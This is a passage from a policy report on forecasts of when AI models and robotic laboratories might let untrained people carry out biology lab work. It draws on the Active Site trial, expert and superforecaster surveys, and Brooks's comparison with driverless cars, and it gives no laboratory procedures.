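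Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks. They included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

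| Group | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, overestimated the beginners most. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, as the former Soviet weapons scientist did when he first said terrorists could easily make such a weapon. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

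The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the beginners with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate rose from the original 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%.

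The risk probably rose less than the success rate because beginners' laboratory skill is only one part of that risk. The estimate also includes accidents at legitimate laboratories, which don't depend on that skill.

The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

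They made these predictions just after seeing a disappointing result, which may have made them too cautious. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected. The predictions also cover only people doing the work by hand with an AI model's advice, not beginners who can use a robotic laboratory.

### Four dates

A forecast that machines will acquire a skill could refer to any of four dates:

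- when a machine first does the task
- when it does the task reliably
- when it becomes cheap and widespread
- when someone with no training can use it

Driverless cars show how much time can pass between a technology's first demonstration and its wide use. In 1987 Rodney Brooks heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway outside Munich. As Brooks recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, many people first saw such cars as practical after a competition in 2007, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the Waymo taxis. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. In 2025 it still operated in only five major American cities, and Brooks expects it to reach ten in 2026.

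| Date | Driverless cars | Robotic laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| First does the task | 1987 | Already, for many techniques |
| Does it reliably | About 2020, in a limited area and with remote help | For some long runs, with people on call |
| Cheap and widespread | Not yet | Not yet |
| Usable without training | About 2020, for passengers | Nobody has shown this |

With driverless cars, the last two dates came in the opposite order. Waymo supplied the expertise, so passengers needed no training from the first day of the service, even though the cars were expensive and rare. Brooks counts three groups of people who still help the cars: customer agents who answer calls, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

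A remote laboratory could open to untrained customers while its robots were still rare, but the company running it could refuse their orders. Someone who wanted to avoid such a company would need to own a machine that worked without the company's staff, and such machines could take much longer to become available. A government could benefit much earlier than either kind of user, because it can pay for an expensive machine and hire trained people to run it as soon as it is reliable enough.

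Ginkgo's remote laboratory may be close to removing the expertise barrier. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a February 2026 demonstration in which conference visitors watched the laboratory run dozens of experiments at once. Some attendees had typed in their requests that morning. But the conference was for specialists in laboratory automation, who would know what to ask for.

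Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, said that automation in his laboratory was roughly where Waymo had been five years earlier. If the comparison holds, robotic laboratories in 2031 would serve paying customers in several places, with human crews supporting them. Kelly sells laboratory automation, so he may be optimistic. But laboratories might advance faster than driverless cars did, because laboratory staff can control everything in the room, whereas a car encounters strangers and bad weather.

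Brooks thinks people often confuse a research result with its effects on the economy. He estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and it takes over 50 years of wide use for a technology to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different.

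ChatGPT is an exception, since it had hundreds of millions of users within three years of its release. Brooks's longest periods also matter less for weapons work than for the economy, because a small group might need only one machine rather than the vast number of robots a company would need to replace a million workers.

### What the dated forecasts assume

Forecasts for general-purpose robots vary widely. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, assuming costs keep falling. McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines* puts most of the growth in robotics between 2035 and 2040, and compares robots to Excel, which people can use without a computer science degree.

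These forecasts are about sales, and a robot that can carry boxes may be useless at a laboratory bench. Brooks's prediction about robot hands is more relevant. He expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. He made this prediction in 2018 and kept it when he reviewed his predictions in mid-2026. He admits he has sometimes been too optimistic.

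The clearest assumptions about AI progress come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers for two scenarios.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
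|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, slow progress includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes, and rapid progress includes autonomous researchers that finish years of work in months or days. In the rapid scenario, much of the expertise barrier would therefore have fallen by 2030, at least for whoever controls the machines.

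According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI at that time. The figure is a forecast of other experts' opinions, not a 23% probability that the scenario will occur, and the institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out.

The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Both groups thought that such a disaster, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. Most of them had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, so these figures are a poor guide to when beginners could make weapons.

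These forecasts suggest that capable general-purpose robots are more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the next few years, but they could arrive by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. None of the forecasts gives a year in which someone without training could run a laboratory.

### What could change the date

AI models already do some of the specialist programming for laboratory automation. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, this lets more people automate laboratory work. Automated systems can also need few staff. *Scientific American* reports that one robotic system at the Innovative Genomics Institute cost $1 million and runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

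Governments are also paying for faster progress. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington state as part of a federal program to connect AI models with automated facilities. Industry leaders and members of Congress worry about China's progress in biotechnology, which makes it harder to argue for going slowly.

Goldberg and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) both suggest that a shortage of good training data could hold back automation. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, worries that researchers will train AI on whatever data already exist instead of paying for better data.

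A machine can become less reliable when it works in harder conditions. Brooks notes that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. NTI says robots are still not widespread in laboratories, and even advanced facilities usually need a person's physical help.

Governments could delay public access even if the technology is ready. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance at 50% that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already available.

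### Signs to watch

Researchers can measure several things that would show whether the barrier is falling, using only harmless tasks.

| Sign | Recent position | Date it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A robot does an unfamiliar, precise task without demonstrations | A leading model failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug | First does the task |
| A laboratory runs for weeks without physical help | Even advanced laboratories usually need an operator | Does it reliably |
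| The price and staffing of a flexible robotic laboratory fall | $1 million and two specialists for one system, $47 million for another | Cheap and widespread |
| Beginners with newer AI models repeat the Active Site trial | 5.2% completed the core tasks in 2025 | Usable without training |
| A beginner commissions a robotic laboratory for a harmless task | Nobody appears to have published a trial | Usable without training |

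A trial of the last kind should count every message from the laboratory's staff, because a helpful employee could supply the expertise the beginner lacks. It should also include some experiments that the organizers deliberately spoil, to see whether the beginner notices.

Repeat trials would detect a sudden fall in the expertise barrier more easily than a gradual one, which trials of the present size could miss for years. By a standard calculation, a trial as large as Active Site's would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 25%. But researchers would need about 650 people in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing the 11% that forecasters expect in 2030 from the internet group's 6.6%.
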